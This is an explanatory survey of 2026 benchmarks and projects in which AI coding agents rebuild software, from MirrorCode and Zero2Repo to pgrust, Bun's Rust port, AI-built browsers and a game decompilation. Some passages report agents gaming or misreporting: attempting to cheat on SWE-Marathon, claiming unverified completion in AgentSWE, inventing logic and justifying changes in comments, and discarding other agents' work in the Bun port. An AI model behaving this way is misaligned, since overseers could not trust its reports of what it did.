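The full benchmark followed in June with 25 programs, from small Unix utilities to interpreters and cryptography tools. Unlike a ProgramBench agent, a MirrorCode agent can run most of the tests while it works. Epoch AI took the tests from the projects' own test suites and from real-world data, and used language models to help generate more. To solve a task, the new program must pass every test, including the hidden ones. The output must match exactly, so a copy that prints 0.1 where the original prints 0.10 fails.

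The best-known case is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the same job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. At the low end of that estimate, assuming 40-hour weeks, the AI cost about $3 for each hour the engineer would have worked.

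The best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a rarely used command that changes date annotations. The task therefore counts as unsolved under MirrorCode's rule, although Epoch AI considers the result near-perfect. The rule is strict, since a program with a 2,000-in-2,001 chance of passing each test independently would pass all 2,001 only about 37% of the time.

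The Decoder reports solve rates across the whole benchmark of 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best models of a year earlier would have reached about 30%. No model solved any of the large programs. Failed copies still typically passed 90% or more of the tests.

One attempt to rebuild one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. It must have fallen short of a complete copy, since no model solved a large program, but it shows that an agent can keep working on one project for weeks.

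Epoch AI also runs a leaderboard for newer models, which uses a different set-up from the June paper.

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode paper | MirrorCode leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 | The 15 medium and large ones |
| Language of the copy | The agent's choice | Six languages for small and medium programs | Two per program, generally Go and Ada |
| Tests the agent can run | None | Most | Most |
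| Limit per attempt | 1,000 steps and 6 hours | 1 billion tokens, except for large programs; no time limit | 10 billion tokens and 7 days |

The leaderboard gives each model three attempts at each program in each language and reports the average share of attempts that pass every test. Its scores are not comparable with the 56% in the paper because it leaves out the ten small programs. For example, a model that solved all ten small programs and four of the others would score 56% on the full set of 25 but 27% on the remaining 15. The leaderboard's larger budget raises scores on medium programs, but its seven-day limit would have stopped the 19-day attempt less than halfway through.

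### Why the two benchmarks disagreed

Differences between models can't explain the early results, because Opus 4.7 was tested on both benchmarks. The scoring threshold can't explain them either, because both benchmarks require a program to pass every test. Models may have memorized some of the original code in training, but this applies to both benchmarks, since both use open-source programs.

The choice of programs explains part of the gap. ProgramBench includes very large programs such as FFmpeg, which probably no model could have rebuilt in six hours. But half of its programs have fewer than 8,635 lines, little more than half the length of gotree, and no model finished any of those either.

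The tests may matter more than the size of the programs. ProgramBench's test-writing agents tried to write tests that run every line of the source code, including lines that run only in rare situations. An agent that can't see the source code has few clues that those situations exist. In MirrorCode, the agent gets example inputs that show what kinds of behaviour the tests cover.

The budgets also look very different, with Opus 4.7 spending 66 times as much on gotree as on an average ProgramBench task. In April, Epoch AI found that agents were still making progress on harder programs when they ran out of tokens. It judged that Opus 4.6 could plausibly rebuild Pkl, a configuration language, with a larger budget (quoted in Axis of Ordinary, *Links for 2026-04-12*, 2026).

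ProgramBench's agents, however, rarely reached their time or step limits. They chose to submit their work in 98.1% of attempts. Only 34 attempts reached the six-hour limit, 29 of them by Opus 4.6, and only one reached 1,000 steps. Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits did not hold the models back. That is probably right for most attempts, so raising the limits alone would probably have changed little. But more work might still have helped. Opus 4.7 stopped after 93 calls on average, and the experiment did not test whether it would have done better with 900.

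The agents probably stopped early because they had no feedback showing that their programs were wrong. When a MirrorCode agent runs the visible tests and 40 fail, the failures show that its program needs more work. A ProgramBench agent has to create its own checks and may stop once its program gives the right output for the inputs it tried. For example, an agent rebuilding the cal command might compare only the months since 1900 and miss the strange output for September 1752, which it could request but has no particular reason to. Carlini's harness for the C compiler avoided this problem by combining tests with a loop that started a new session whenever an agent stopped.

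Visible tests also directly improve the odds of passing every test. Suppose a program has 770 tests, and 34% of them are hidden, which is MirrorCode's average. An agent that keeps working until it passes all the visible tests then has only the 262 hidden ones left to pass. If it has an independent 99% chance on each of those, it will pass them all about 7% of the time, compared with 0.04% if all 770 are hidden. The real advantage is probably larger, because fixing a fault that a visible test reveals often fixes hidden cases as well.

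Visible tests and their effect on when agents stop probably account for much of the disagreement. The cleanest way to check would be to run the same model on the same ProgramBench tasks twice, once with no tests and once with two-thirds of them visible, restarting the agent in both cases until it had used the same number of tokens. A large remaining gap in scores would mean that feedback from the tests was the main cause, while a small one would mean that the agents had mostly been stopping too early.

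Which condition is more realistic depends on the situation. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* recommends giving agents some feedback from the tests, partly because engineers usually have it. A team replacing its own well-tested software does have that feedback. But a company copying a competitor's product, or replacing an old system whose source code and tests it has lost, has to work out for itself what to check, as a ProgramBench agent does.

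## How well does AI build a program from a description or a user interface?

An agent given only a written description can't run the original program to check its behavior, so it has to decide for itself anything the description leaves out. The best agents still do well. In October 2026, one rebuilt 15 of 17 projects closely enough to pass every hidden test. By comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7% on ProgramBench in September, which was among the top results on that benchmark. Agents that see only a product's screen do much worse than those given a description.

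### What a description leaves out

A thorough description of a program can be more useful to an agent than an executable, because it lists odd cases that the agent would not think to try. For example, an agent might have to write the cal command from one line of text, "print a calendar for any month from year 1 to 9999". If it gave September 1752 thirty ordinary days, the output would fit the text but fail a test based on the original command, which leaves out eleven days that month. One more sentence about the missing days would let the agent get the month right without running cal.

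*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) gives the example of a request to make a query "fast". A colleague would probably ask how fast and under what workload. An agent may decide for itself and return code that looks finished, and it is then hard to tell the agent's assumptions from the person's.

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how vague requirements affect agents' performance. It started with full requirements for working open-source projects and removed details to make three vaguer versions. The agent could question a simulated user, which answered only from the full requirements. Agents did best when given the full requirements, and asking questions made up only part of the difference. Learning more of the missing details did not reliably raise the share of tests passed, so agents must sometimes have learned a requirement and then failed to build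 it.

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends looking for gaps in a description by having two engineers, or two language models, build the program from it. Any difference in how the two programs behave points to an ambiguity. This is differential testing applied to the description. The method misses any gap that both builders fill the same way, which seems likely to happen when both are models trained on similar code.

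A full enough description can apparently make up for much of what an agent loses without the executable. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found the developers' own documentation for a sample of ProgramBench's programs "severely underspecified". They had agents write new specifications for 165 of the programs, typically about 5,600 words long, that covered every behaviour in the tests. The programs that six models built from these specifications passed 82% of the tests on average, and GPT-6 Astra's passed 93%. Few attempts in ProgramBench's first results came close to that. Newer models account for some of the improvement, but the specifications were also unusually good, because the team added detail wherever an unclear passage made a trial build fail.

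### Zero2Repo

In 2024, agents filling in the Python libraries of *Commit0* passed some tests but never fully reproduced a library. Zero2Repo gives agents only a requirements document and an interface contract, with no code to fill in. Language models wrote both documents after reading the source code, documentation and tests of a real open-source project. They also disguised the names, so Click, a popular Python framework for command-line programs, became "Optlyn".

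The requirements cover errors and limits as well as normal use. For instance, the TOML reader must fail with an error if a user's converter returns a list, and that error must differ from the one for invalid TOML. Before releasing a task, the team checked that a version of the original project passed all the hidden tests and that deliberately broken versions failed.

The agent has two hours and can write its own tests, but it gets no information from the hidden ones. It submits by writing a one-line file. The harness then copies the workspace into a fresh container with no network access and runs between 80 and 585 hidden tests, all of which must pass. Nine of the 17 projects are in Python, and the rest are in TypeScript, Go, C, C++ and Zig.

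Yang and colleagues report results for 18 combinations of model and harness as of 18 October, with one attempt per project. These are five of them:

| Model | Harness | Projects solved | Cost of all 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 15 | $80.57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 14 | $195.69 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 12 | $80.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 11 | $178.33 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | OpenCode | 7 | $3.36 |

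Changing the harness moved both leading models by three projects, though some of that may be luck, since each combination had only one attempt.

Across all 18 combinations, 134 of 306 attempts succeeded. Of the 172 that didn't, 51 never received a full set of test results, mostly because the agent ran out of time or ended its session without writing the submission file. Ninety-five of the other 121 passed at least 90% of the tests, and 23 passed at least 99%. GPT-6 Astra in Codex failed a project for reading and writing YAML, another configuration format, on 2 tests out of 507. No combination solved a navigation filter written in C, although one attempt passed 316 of its 320 tests.

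GPT-6 Astra in Codex used about 15 minutes per project on average, so it had plenty of time left to look for those last faults. It may not have been able to detect them, since Egashira and colleagues found that the tests agents write from a specification catch fewer than 60% of deliberately planted faults.

The first 11 projects were chosen to be well known, so the models had probably seen their code in training. Agents solved these projects in 51% of attempts and the six later ones in 31%. Familiarity may explain part of that gap, but it doesn't guarantee success, since only 2 of the 18 combinations rebuilt Click.

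### Standards and course assignments

A published standard is an unusually good description of a program because it is meant to let people working independently write compatible software. *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gave agents the standards and reference documents for 22 pieces of software, including a ZIP decoder and parsers for HTML and Python. The agents had to write each one in MoonBit, a young language with little published code, so they were unlikely to reproduce a finished solution from their training data. A model may still have learned how a ZIP decoder works from code in another language.

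The agents could see 10% of the tests. They could also submit their program repeatedly and learn each time whether it had passed the hidden tests, which Zero2Repo doesn't allow. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 19 of the 22 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 10. All three solved all six easy tasks. Of the eight hard tasks, they solved five, four and one, respectively.

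Failures ranged from missing one test to missing all of them. Opus 4.6 passed 344 of 345 tests for YAML, but it wrote 17,000 lines for the Python parser and passed none of the 653 tests. A single fault that stopped the whole program from working could explain the score of zero.

The task based on the JavaScript standard shows how much persistence can matter. GPT-5.3-Codex stopped after 45 minutes, when its program passed 108 of 618 tests. The older GPT-5.2-Codex worked for 42 hours and wrote 33,000 lines, and its program passed 604. Neither model solved the task, and GPT-5.3-Codex evidently gave up even though it could have found out that its program was failing.

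On the hard tasks, the agents spent 41% to 65% of their recorded actions reading existing code and 13% to 25% writing code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reading has become the bottleneck. The figures show where the effort went, but they don't show that reading held the agents back. GPT-5.3-Codex spent the smallest share of its actions on reading and solved the most hard tasks.

*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 20 problems from a platform for undergraduate computing courses, most of them in C++. Some came with part of the code already written. An agent could submit 2 to 18 times per problem, and each time it received a verdict such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded". Tests made up 80% of the score, and a language model's review of the code made up the rest.

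The best combination, GPT-5 in Codex, scored 77.85 out of 100. The paper also reports an acceptance rate of 27.38%. This is the share of all submissions that passed, so failed attempts lower it even if the agent later solved the problem.

The models date from 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the mistakes are instructive because the agents missed requirements that were stated in the text. Every agent left seat management out of a train-ticket system. For a bookshop program that had to match keywords exactly, agents wrote searches that matched parts of words, so a search for "math" also found "mathematics".

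### Very long tasks and whole products

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled 20 tasks that they estimate would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Eight reproduce libraries or tools, five clone web products, and seven involve machine learning or optimisation. Several are ports, such as rewriting Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers, from Go to Rust. Its scores therefore don't measure only how well agents work from a description.

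In June, none of the 13 combinations of model and harness succeeded in more than 30% of attempts. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each combination had five attempts per task. The time limits ranged from two to ten hours, but the agents didn't know them.

Desai and colleagues classified 526 failures on about half of the tasks. In 42% the code didn't work, in 31% the agent ran out of time, and in 15% it tried to cheat. In the rest, it stopped too early or checked its work badly. Nearly all the failures showed some weakness in checking, and better tests might have exposed the fault before the agent submitted. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) saw similar problems when coding agents built other agents from written requirements. Some of the built agents looked complete in the code but did little when run, and the coding agents claimed without evidence that they had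 finished.

Longer attempts at SWE-Marathon tasks did not succeed more often. Within each task, the top fifth of attempts by token use passed 8.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the bottom fifth. Agents that are stuck also use more tokens (one issued the same command 877 times in a row), so this doesn't mean that a larger token budget hurts.

*SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) extended the web-product part to 12 tasks, including clones of the scheduling service Calendly and the online-shop system Shopify. The benchmark comes from Mercor, which sells evaluation data and so has a commercial interest in showing where models fail. The agent gets a written specification that names the product and details how other programs should communicate with it, but never sees the real product. Automated tests decide half the score, and another agent decides the rest by using the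 finished clone in a browser.

In August, GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 74% of the checks, the highest of eight models, and GLM-5.2 passed 27%, the lowest. The clones often failed when two things happened at once. For example, if two customers pay for a shop's last mug at the same moment, a correct program reserves it for the first customer before checking the stock for the second. A faulty program checks the stock for both before reserving the mug, so it confirms both orders. The Shopify clone sold the last item twice in 22 of 24 attempts, and the Calendly clone booked two people into the same slot in 16 of 24. In 18 attempts, the Calendly clone also offered appointments during the hour that clocks skip in spring.

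Chauhan and colleagues compare each product's basic features with its hardest one. Shopify clones passed 72% of the tests for basic features and 8% of those for the hardest. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because choosing the best and worst groups of tests for each product would produce a gap in almost any data. But the averages by type of feature also suggest a real difference, with clones passing 79% of login tests and only 43% of tests involving time.

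### Rebuilding an app from its screen

In SWE-Recreation, the agent gets no description and must learn what an app does by using it. Xu and colleagues collected 54 websites and Android apps and wrote 1,446 hidden requirements for them. They tested five systems on 42 of the apps in November, with one attempt per app. A replica earns full credit for each workflow that works, half for one that partly works, and a quarter for a placeholder.

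Kimi K3 did best with an average score of 0.53, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 0.47. Claude Opus 4.8 came last with 0.28. Kimi K3's replicas fully reproduced only 22.9% of the requirements. GPT-6 Astra, which led on Zero2Repo, might have scored higher, but it served as the judge and did not compete.

A model examined screenshots from each agent's exploration to see how many of the features the agent had discovered. It found evidence that Kimi K3 had reached the relevant part of the app for 38% of the requirements, compared with 19% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 took an average of 59 exploratory actions per app, while Kimi K3 took 134, although the limits did not force either agent to stop.

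Kimi K3 did not always fully reproduce the features it found, earning an average credit of 0.60 on the requirements it had visibly reached. A rough calculation from the averages gives about 0.49 on the others, which is surprisingly high for features it had apparently never seen. The screenshots examined were only a sample, so the judge may have missed some of the exploration. Kimi K3 may also have guessed correctly, since a model can build a to-do list from how such apps usually work, without opening every menu.

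The type of feature affects where agents fail. On the websites, no system visibly reached any feature that automates tasks or repeats them on a schedule, and the average credit for these was 0.06. The systems reached 32% of the requirements in which one mathematical object depends on another, but earned only a third of the credit on those. When an agent reaches a feature but loses credit, the scores can't show whether it misunderstood the feature or built it badly, because the replica is broken either way.

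### Why the scores differ so much

| Benchmark (2026) | Starting point | Feedback from the scoring tests | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero2Repo (October) | Detailed requirements and interface | None | 15 of 17 projects pass every test |
| SWE-AGI (February) | Published standards and interface | 10% of the tests, and pass or fail on the rest | 19 of 22 tasks pass every test |
| ProjDevBench (February) | Course assignments, some with code | A verdict on each submission | 77.85 points out of 100 |
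| SWE-Marathon (June) | Descriptions or existing code | Some visible checks on most tasks | Under 30% of attempts succeed |
| SWE-Marathon-Ext (August) | Product specification | None | 74% of checks passed on average |
| SWE-Recreation (November) | The app's screen | None | 0.53 average credit |

The scoring rule accounts for some of the spread. The 74% on SWE-Marathon-Ext is a much weaker result than Zero2Repo's 15 of 17, or 88%, because about a quarter of the SWE-Marathon-Ext checks failed, while all 15 solved Zero2Repo projects passed every test. If Zero2Repo gave partial credit, most of its judged failures would score above 90%.

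The size of the tasks probably explains most of SWE-Marathon's low scores. Its agents had at most ten hours for work that would take an expert at least a week, and nearly a third of the classified failures were timeouts. SWE-AGI, by contrast, set no limit on time or cost.

The most important difference between Zero2Repo and the other two benchmarks, SWE-Recreation and ProgramBench, is what the agent is given at the start. Zero2Repo's requirements state every behaviour that its tests check. In the other two, the agent has to discover much of that behaviour itself, and it loses points for anything it doesn't think to try. Before Zero2Repo's requirements could list the odd cases, language models had to find them by reading the finished program's source code and tests, which don't exist for software that nobody has written yet.

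## Can AI rewrite databases, browsers and games?

In 2026, programmers also used agents to work on much larger programs than those in most benchmarks, including the PostgreSQL database, web browsers and a commercial game. These projects had no fixed scoring rule, so the person in charge had to decide what counted as correct.

### PostgreSQL in Rust

PostgreSQL is a free database developed over nearly 40 years, with about a million lines of C. Its regression suite contains tens of thousands of SQL queries and the output each should produce. Michael Malis, who had spent years running a very large PostgreSQL installation, began rewriting PostgreSQL in Rust in April because he wanted a version whose internals were easier to change.

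In *pgrust*, Malis describes having Codex read the PostgreSQL source, explain each component to him, and then write a minimal version of it in Rust. The database could run real queries after about three hours. After two weeks it had 250,000 lines and passed a third of the tests. By then up to 17 agents were working at once, and Malis no longer read most of their code.

The size of a feature was a poor guide to its difficulty. Codex took longer to let users attach comments to tables than to add most of the support for JSON data. According to Malis, this is because a small feature often requires changing existing code, while a large one may be mostly new code.

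*Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?* (Feng, 2026) follows the project from there. Malis opened eight Codex accounts for a total of $1,600 a month, and by early May the program passed 96% of the tests, with about 1,800 queries still failing. In June he replaced this code with a version that began as a mechanical translation of PostgreSQL's C into Rust by a tool called c2rust. The translation could already run the test suite, but much of it was marked "unsafe", which turns off some of the memory checks that make Rust attractive. Claude then rewrote and audited it piece by piece. After 13 days the project had 2.4 million lines of Rust and passed all 46,066 queries.

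Feng, who founded the PostgreSQL distribution Pigsty, concludes that a clean-room rewrite failed and a translation succeeded. But the first attempt wasn't a clean-room rewrite, because Codex had the source code, and it's hard to call it a failure when it reached 96% after about a month. The two attempts also used different models. The comparison does support the claim that it is easier to clean up a program that already behaves correctly than to add thirty years of edge cases one at a time.

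The test result looks sound. Feng had Claude compare 18 of the project's test files with PostgreSQL's official copies, and all were identical. But the project's standard test run uses one connection at a time and switches off fsync, the operation that forces data onto the disk. A database that confirms a payment before the record reaches the disk can lose the payment in a power cut, and it would still pass the standard run. Malis had found a related bug in his early version that kept some changes from reaching the disk. Passing the original tests didn't guarantee that PostgreSQL's data was safe either, since its developers discovered only in 2018 that they had misunderstood for twenty years how Linux reports fsync errors.

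The programmer Dan Luu is more positive. In *We should be more ambitious with the software we build*, he points out that Malis's testing has exposed real bugs in PostgreSQL. One could make JSON queries return wrong results, another was an overflow in the type for amounts of money, and several were memory errors in the code that loads dictionaries for text search. Because a reference program can have bugs, someone has to decide whether a copy should reproduce them or report them. Luu admits that he would have dismissed the project if he didn't know Malis, but the bug reports are on PostgreSQL's public mailing list, so his evidence doesn't depend on trusting either of them. The reports show that the testing is serious, but not that pgrust is reliable, and Luu doesn't say it is free of bugs.

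Since then, pgrust has moved away from copying how PostgreSQL computes answers, though PostgreSQL can still be used to check them. *Rebuilding Postgres for 300x faster analytics* (2026), which Malis published in August, reports that version 0.2 was 30% faster than PostgreSQL on transactions and 300 times as fast on ClickBench, a test of large analytical queries. Little of this speedup comes from Rust. Malis credits a redesigned query engine with about a tenfold gain, and the project had also changed how it stores data.

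### Bun, from Zig to Rust

A similar translation has already reached ordinary users. Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, was tired of memory bugs that Rust's compiler would have caught. In May, agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun's 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

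Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide for the other agents. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, agents began using git commands that set aside or discarded one another's work, so he banned those commands. Up to about 64 agents worked at once. One agent translated each file, and two others reviewed the translation for mistakes. The reviewers saw the changes without the translator's reasoning and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

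Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same suite could test both versions. On Linux, the suite has about 60,000 tests containing more than a million checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and a few days later the whole suite passed on six platforms. Sumner checked that the agents hadn't skipped any tests. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's pay-per-use prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

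The new version still introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line added a file to a list and checked the result inside an "assert", a statement that programmers use to catch mistakes. Zig runs the code inside Bun's assert in every build. The Rust equivalent that Claude chose is removed from the version that users get, so that version never added the file. Another bug cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects reached but no test did.

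### Why browsers are hard

The web has public standards and large conformance suites, which are collections of tests that any browser can run. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, calls these suites the "cheat code" for building a browser with AI. Even so, most browsers use one of three engines: Chrome's Blink, Safari's WebKit and Firefox's Gecko.

Browsers are hard to reproduce partly because a single page uses many features together, so rare errors add up, as they do across ProgramBench's hundreds of tests per program. An error in one heading's height also pushes everything below it out of place. A browser also needs an engine to run JavaScript and a huge number of functions that let a page's code store data, draw or play sound, all of which must be fast. Because this code comes from strangers, the browser must withstand pages designed to attack it, and conformance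 suites barely test this.

### Cursor's thousands of agents

On 14 January 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, announced that agents had spent close to a week building a browser "from scratch" and had written over a million lines of code. Some agents planned the work and others carried it out, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether the project was finished. Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, described the set-up to Willison (2026) in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. At the peak, about 2,000 agents worked at once, running mostly on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They had the web standards in their project folder and compared screenshots of their browser's output with correct images. Nobody could steer them once a run had started.

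Two days after the announcement, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that neither the published code nor any of the previous 100 versions compiled. Lin later explained that the harness tolerated small errors because making agents wait until every change compiled would have slowed all of them down. Cursor had therefore announced a browser without giving anyone a version they could run. The browser may have worked earlier, since 100 versions cover only a few minutes at the peak rate of thousands of changes an hour.

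Cursor soon fixed this, and Willison got the browser working on 19 January. Google's home page was legible, though a huge plus icon appeared near the search button. JavaScript was off because an agent had disabled the unfinished engine.

"From scratch" was also an exaggeration. The commenter nindalf found that the browser used existing libraries to run JavaScript and to parse web pages and style sheets. The parsing libraries came from the Servo browser project, and he called the result Servo "with extra steps". That overstates the reuse, since parsing is only the first stage of displaying a page, and the rendering faults suggest that much of the rest was new. But the agents had also used an existing library for two common page layouts. Lin said he had never told them which parts to write themselves.

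Cursor's browser project may not have needed thousands of agents. In response to it, the developer embedding-shapes used a single Codex agent and no outside Rust libraries to write a program that displays web pages. Willison reports that this took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with roughly 1.6 million lines for Cursor's. Both programs do far less than a full browser.

### A browser built by one agent at a time

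Senko Rašić, a software developer, started building a browser with Claude in early October and reported on the first seven weeks in November. He told Claude which sites should work, such as the BBC, Wikipedia and GitHub, but refused to take part in technical decisions. When Claude asked him to choose between options, he told it to do whatever it recommended. In *AI is building me a web browser*, Rašić (2026) says he has never looked at the code and couldn't review it, because he doesn't know Rust.

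He forbade Claude to copy code from other browsers or use their engines, and required it to write all the browser-specific code itself. Claude could use Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, as a reference for correct behavior. It wrote small test pages, ran them in Chromium and made the new browser do the same thing. On a BBC page, the new browser placed all 2,745 elements within two pixels of where Chromium puts them.

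At first Claude ran many agents in parallel, and they kept editing the same files. Resolving the conflicts used up tokens so fast that Rašić expected the project to collapse. He then allowed only one feature at a time, and it has gone smoothly since. Cursor reported few conflicts with far more agents, which it attributed to its planners dividing up the work well. Rašić's approach is slower, but he was only using the spare capacity of a $100-a-month subscription. The same work would have cost $7,000 to $10,000 at pay-per-use prices.

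The browser has about 400,000 lines of Rust and 500,000 lines of tests. Rašić uses it to read websites. It works poorly with complex web applications because it lacks many of the functions they call, and its JavaScript engine, unlike fast ones, doesn't compile code to machine instructions as it runs. It also saves nothing to disk. He ignores the public conformance tests, so nobody knows how well it handles sites that aren't on his list.

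Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer who posts as polyglotfacto, had argued after Cursor's announcement that unsupervised AI can't write a browser engine and that the work needs an expert in web standards. Rašić's browser is good evidence against this if a browser engine only has to work well enough for someone to read the news. It doesn't show whether unsupervised agents could make a browser fast and safe enough for the general public.

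### Rebuilding a game from its machine code

Maurice Heumann and several collaborators spent three months using AI agents to turn a first-person shooter back into C++ source code, a process called decompilation. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) doesn't name the game, but Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* identifies it as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, from 2009. Heumann's agents ran on ordinary Claude and Codex subscriptions and, unlike the agents in ProgramBench, could use a decompiler.

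In the first month, three agents decompiled about 80% of the game while a fourth reviewed their code. The game started, showed its main menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable, but it was wrong. The agents had invented some logic, removed other logic they thought unnecessary, and misjudged how the game arranged its data in memory. Where the original read a setting directly from memory, the new code searched for it in a table, which was far slower.

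The reviewer missed much of this because Heumann had never defined what "correct" meant. He had also asked for a more modern and portable game, so a difference from the original could look like an improvement. When an agent left a comment justifying a change, the reviewer tended to accept it. Sumner had noticed similar comments during the Bun rewrite, and told his reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. Heumann put off the modernisation and decided he needed an automatic check that would compare each function with the original and pass or fail it.

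Byte matching is one such check. A programmer compiles the reconstructed source with the same compiler and settings the original developers used, and the function passes only if every byte of machine code is the same. According to Chris Lewis, who used the method on a Nintendo 64 game, the code has to use the same registers and put its instructions in the same order (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*).

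Suppose the game stores a player's health 64 bytes into the player's record, and an agent wrongly puts it at 68 in every function. A behaviour test could miss this for the same reason that TinyMonOS's assembler bug went unnoticed. Byte matching catches the mistake because the original instruction contains the number 64.

A match also guarantees that two functions behave the same way on every input, including untested ones, provided the functions and data they use are identical too. No set of behaviour tests can establish this. However, byte matching rejects a lot of correct code. Replacing `health < 20` with `20 > health` doesn't change how the game behaves, but it might make the compiler pick different instructions. The method also needs the original compiler and can't be used to check a port to another language. It doesn't measure whether the source is readable, and a perfect match includes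 all the original's bugs.

Tom's Hardware reports that 83% of the game's functions now match byte for byte. Some of the other 17% probably also behave correctly, but byte matching can't show how many. Lewis's agents got stuck on some functions, and he instructed them to move on after ten attempts without progress. Lewis's *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* describes a short trial in which Opus, a stronger model, matched five of seven functions that Sonnet 4.5 had failed to match, so at least some of the failures depend on which model is used.

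Heumann's project used more than 500 billion tokens. At the Bun rewrite's average price per token, that would cost about $1 million, but the actual cost was probably lower because the agents often used cheaper models.

### What people use

Of these projects, only Bun has clearly reached large numbers of people. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has run on Bun's Rust version since 17 June. Willison confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy. The database company Prisma chose the Rust version for the public test of a new service after finding that it fixed memory leaks and connection failures in the old one.

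Feng thinks ownership made the difference. The team that rewrote Bun already maintained it, knew its users and could fix whatever broke, whereas pgrust started from PostgreSQL's code without its developers. When he wrote in July, pgrust had no known public deployments and couldn't run PostgreSQL's more than 1,600 existing extensions. *pgrust v0.4-beta* (Malis, 2026) still described the October release as a beta with parts left to stabilise.

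Rašić uses his browser every day, mostly to open links he doesn't want tracking him. Cursor built its browser only to test the harness, and Lin said it was never meant to be usable. Suiche (2026), in *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, describes another demonstration, a kernel modelled on Windows that starts in an emulator and passes its own tests. Those tests don't show that it could run Windows programs. PlayGround.ru's *Activision удалила материалы ИИ-декомпиляции Call of Duty* reports that Activision had material from the Call of Duty project taken down, so players may never get to try that version of the game.

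## Can AI build simulators?

AI agents have built simulators of old computers, circuits, stars and the early universe. The evidence is thinner than for compilers. Most of it comes from the people who ran the agents, often from a single attempt. The published tests of the scientific simulators are also far smaller than Regehr's random testing of Carlini's compiler.

Some simulators imitate a machine. An emulator lets a PC run software written for a different computer, and an instruction-set simulator reproduces what a processor does with each instruction. Their results have to match the machine's exactly, because software written for that machine may depend on any detail of it. Other simulators imitate nature, such as the gas inside a star. Their outputs are approximate, so two good programs can disagree slightly, and someone has to decide how much disagreement to accept.

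### Emulators

The Z80 is the processor in the ZX Spectrum, a 1980s home computer. Most of its arithmetic instructions set flags, single bits that record facts such as whether the result was zero. Two undocumented flags usually copy two bits of the result, but after some instructions they copy bits from elsewhere. An exact emulator has to reproduce this too.

Shortly after Carlini published his compiler, the programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, had Claude Code write a Z80 emulator in C. He used one session to collect documentation from the web, then deleted that session in case it had seen other emulators' code, and started a new one without internet access. The agent finished the emulator, about 1,200 lines, in 20 to 30 minutes without further help. Antirez reports in *ZOT* that it passes all 67 tests in ZEXDOC, which covers the documented flags, and all 67 in ZEXALL, which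 adds the undocumented ones. These results are stronger evidence than the project's own 154 unit tests, because someone else wrote ZEXDOC and ZEXALL.

Even here, whether the emulator is "exact" depends on the level of detail. It runs one whole instruction at a time and counts the clock cycles the instruction would have taken, but it doesn't simulate the signals on the processor's wires during the instruction. Antirez says that in practice no Spectrum software depends on those signals.

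The agent then took ten minutes to build a Spectrum emulator around the processor, and it ran the game *Jetpac* at once. Loading programs from cassette was harder. The Spectrum distinguishes a 0 from a 1 by timing the pulses on the tape, which last 855 clock cycles for a 0 and 1,710 for a 1. The agent got some of this timing wrong and couldn't easily watch the screen. antirez told it to restructure the code so that the tape signal could change between any two instructions, and loading worked a few minutes later.

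Agents have done much worse at emulating whole game consoles. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests its harness on EmulatorBench, in which agents write emulators for 16 game systems in Rust. The agent gets a specification and diagnostic tests but no existing emulator. In preliminary results from August, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.275 out of 1 in the Prime Agent harness and 0.228 in Codex. GLM-5.2 scored 0.208 in Prime Agent and zero in another harness. Agents in Prime Agent did reproduce two consoles, the Sega Genesis and the Game Boy Color. An emulator has to keep a console's graphics and sound chips synchronized with its processor, which probably makes the job much harder than emulating a Z80 alone.

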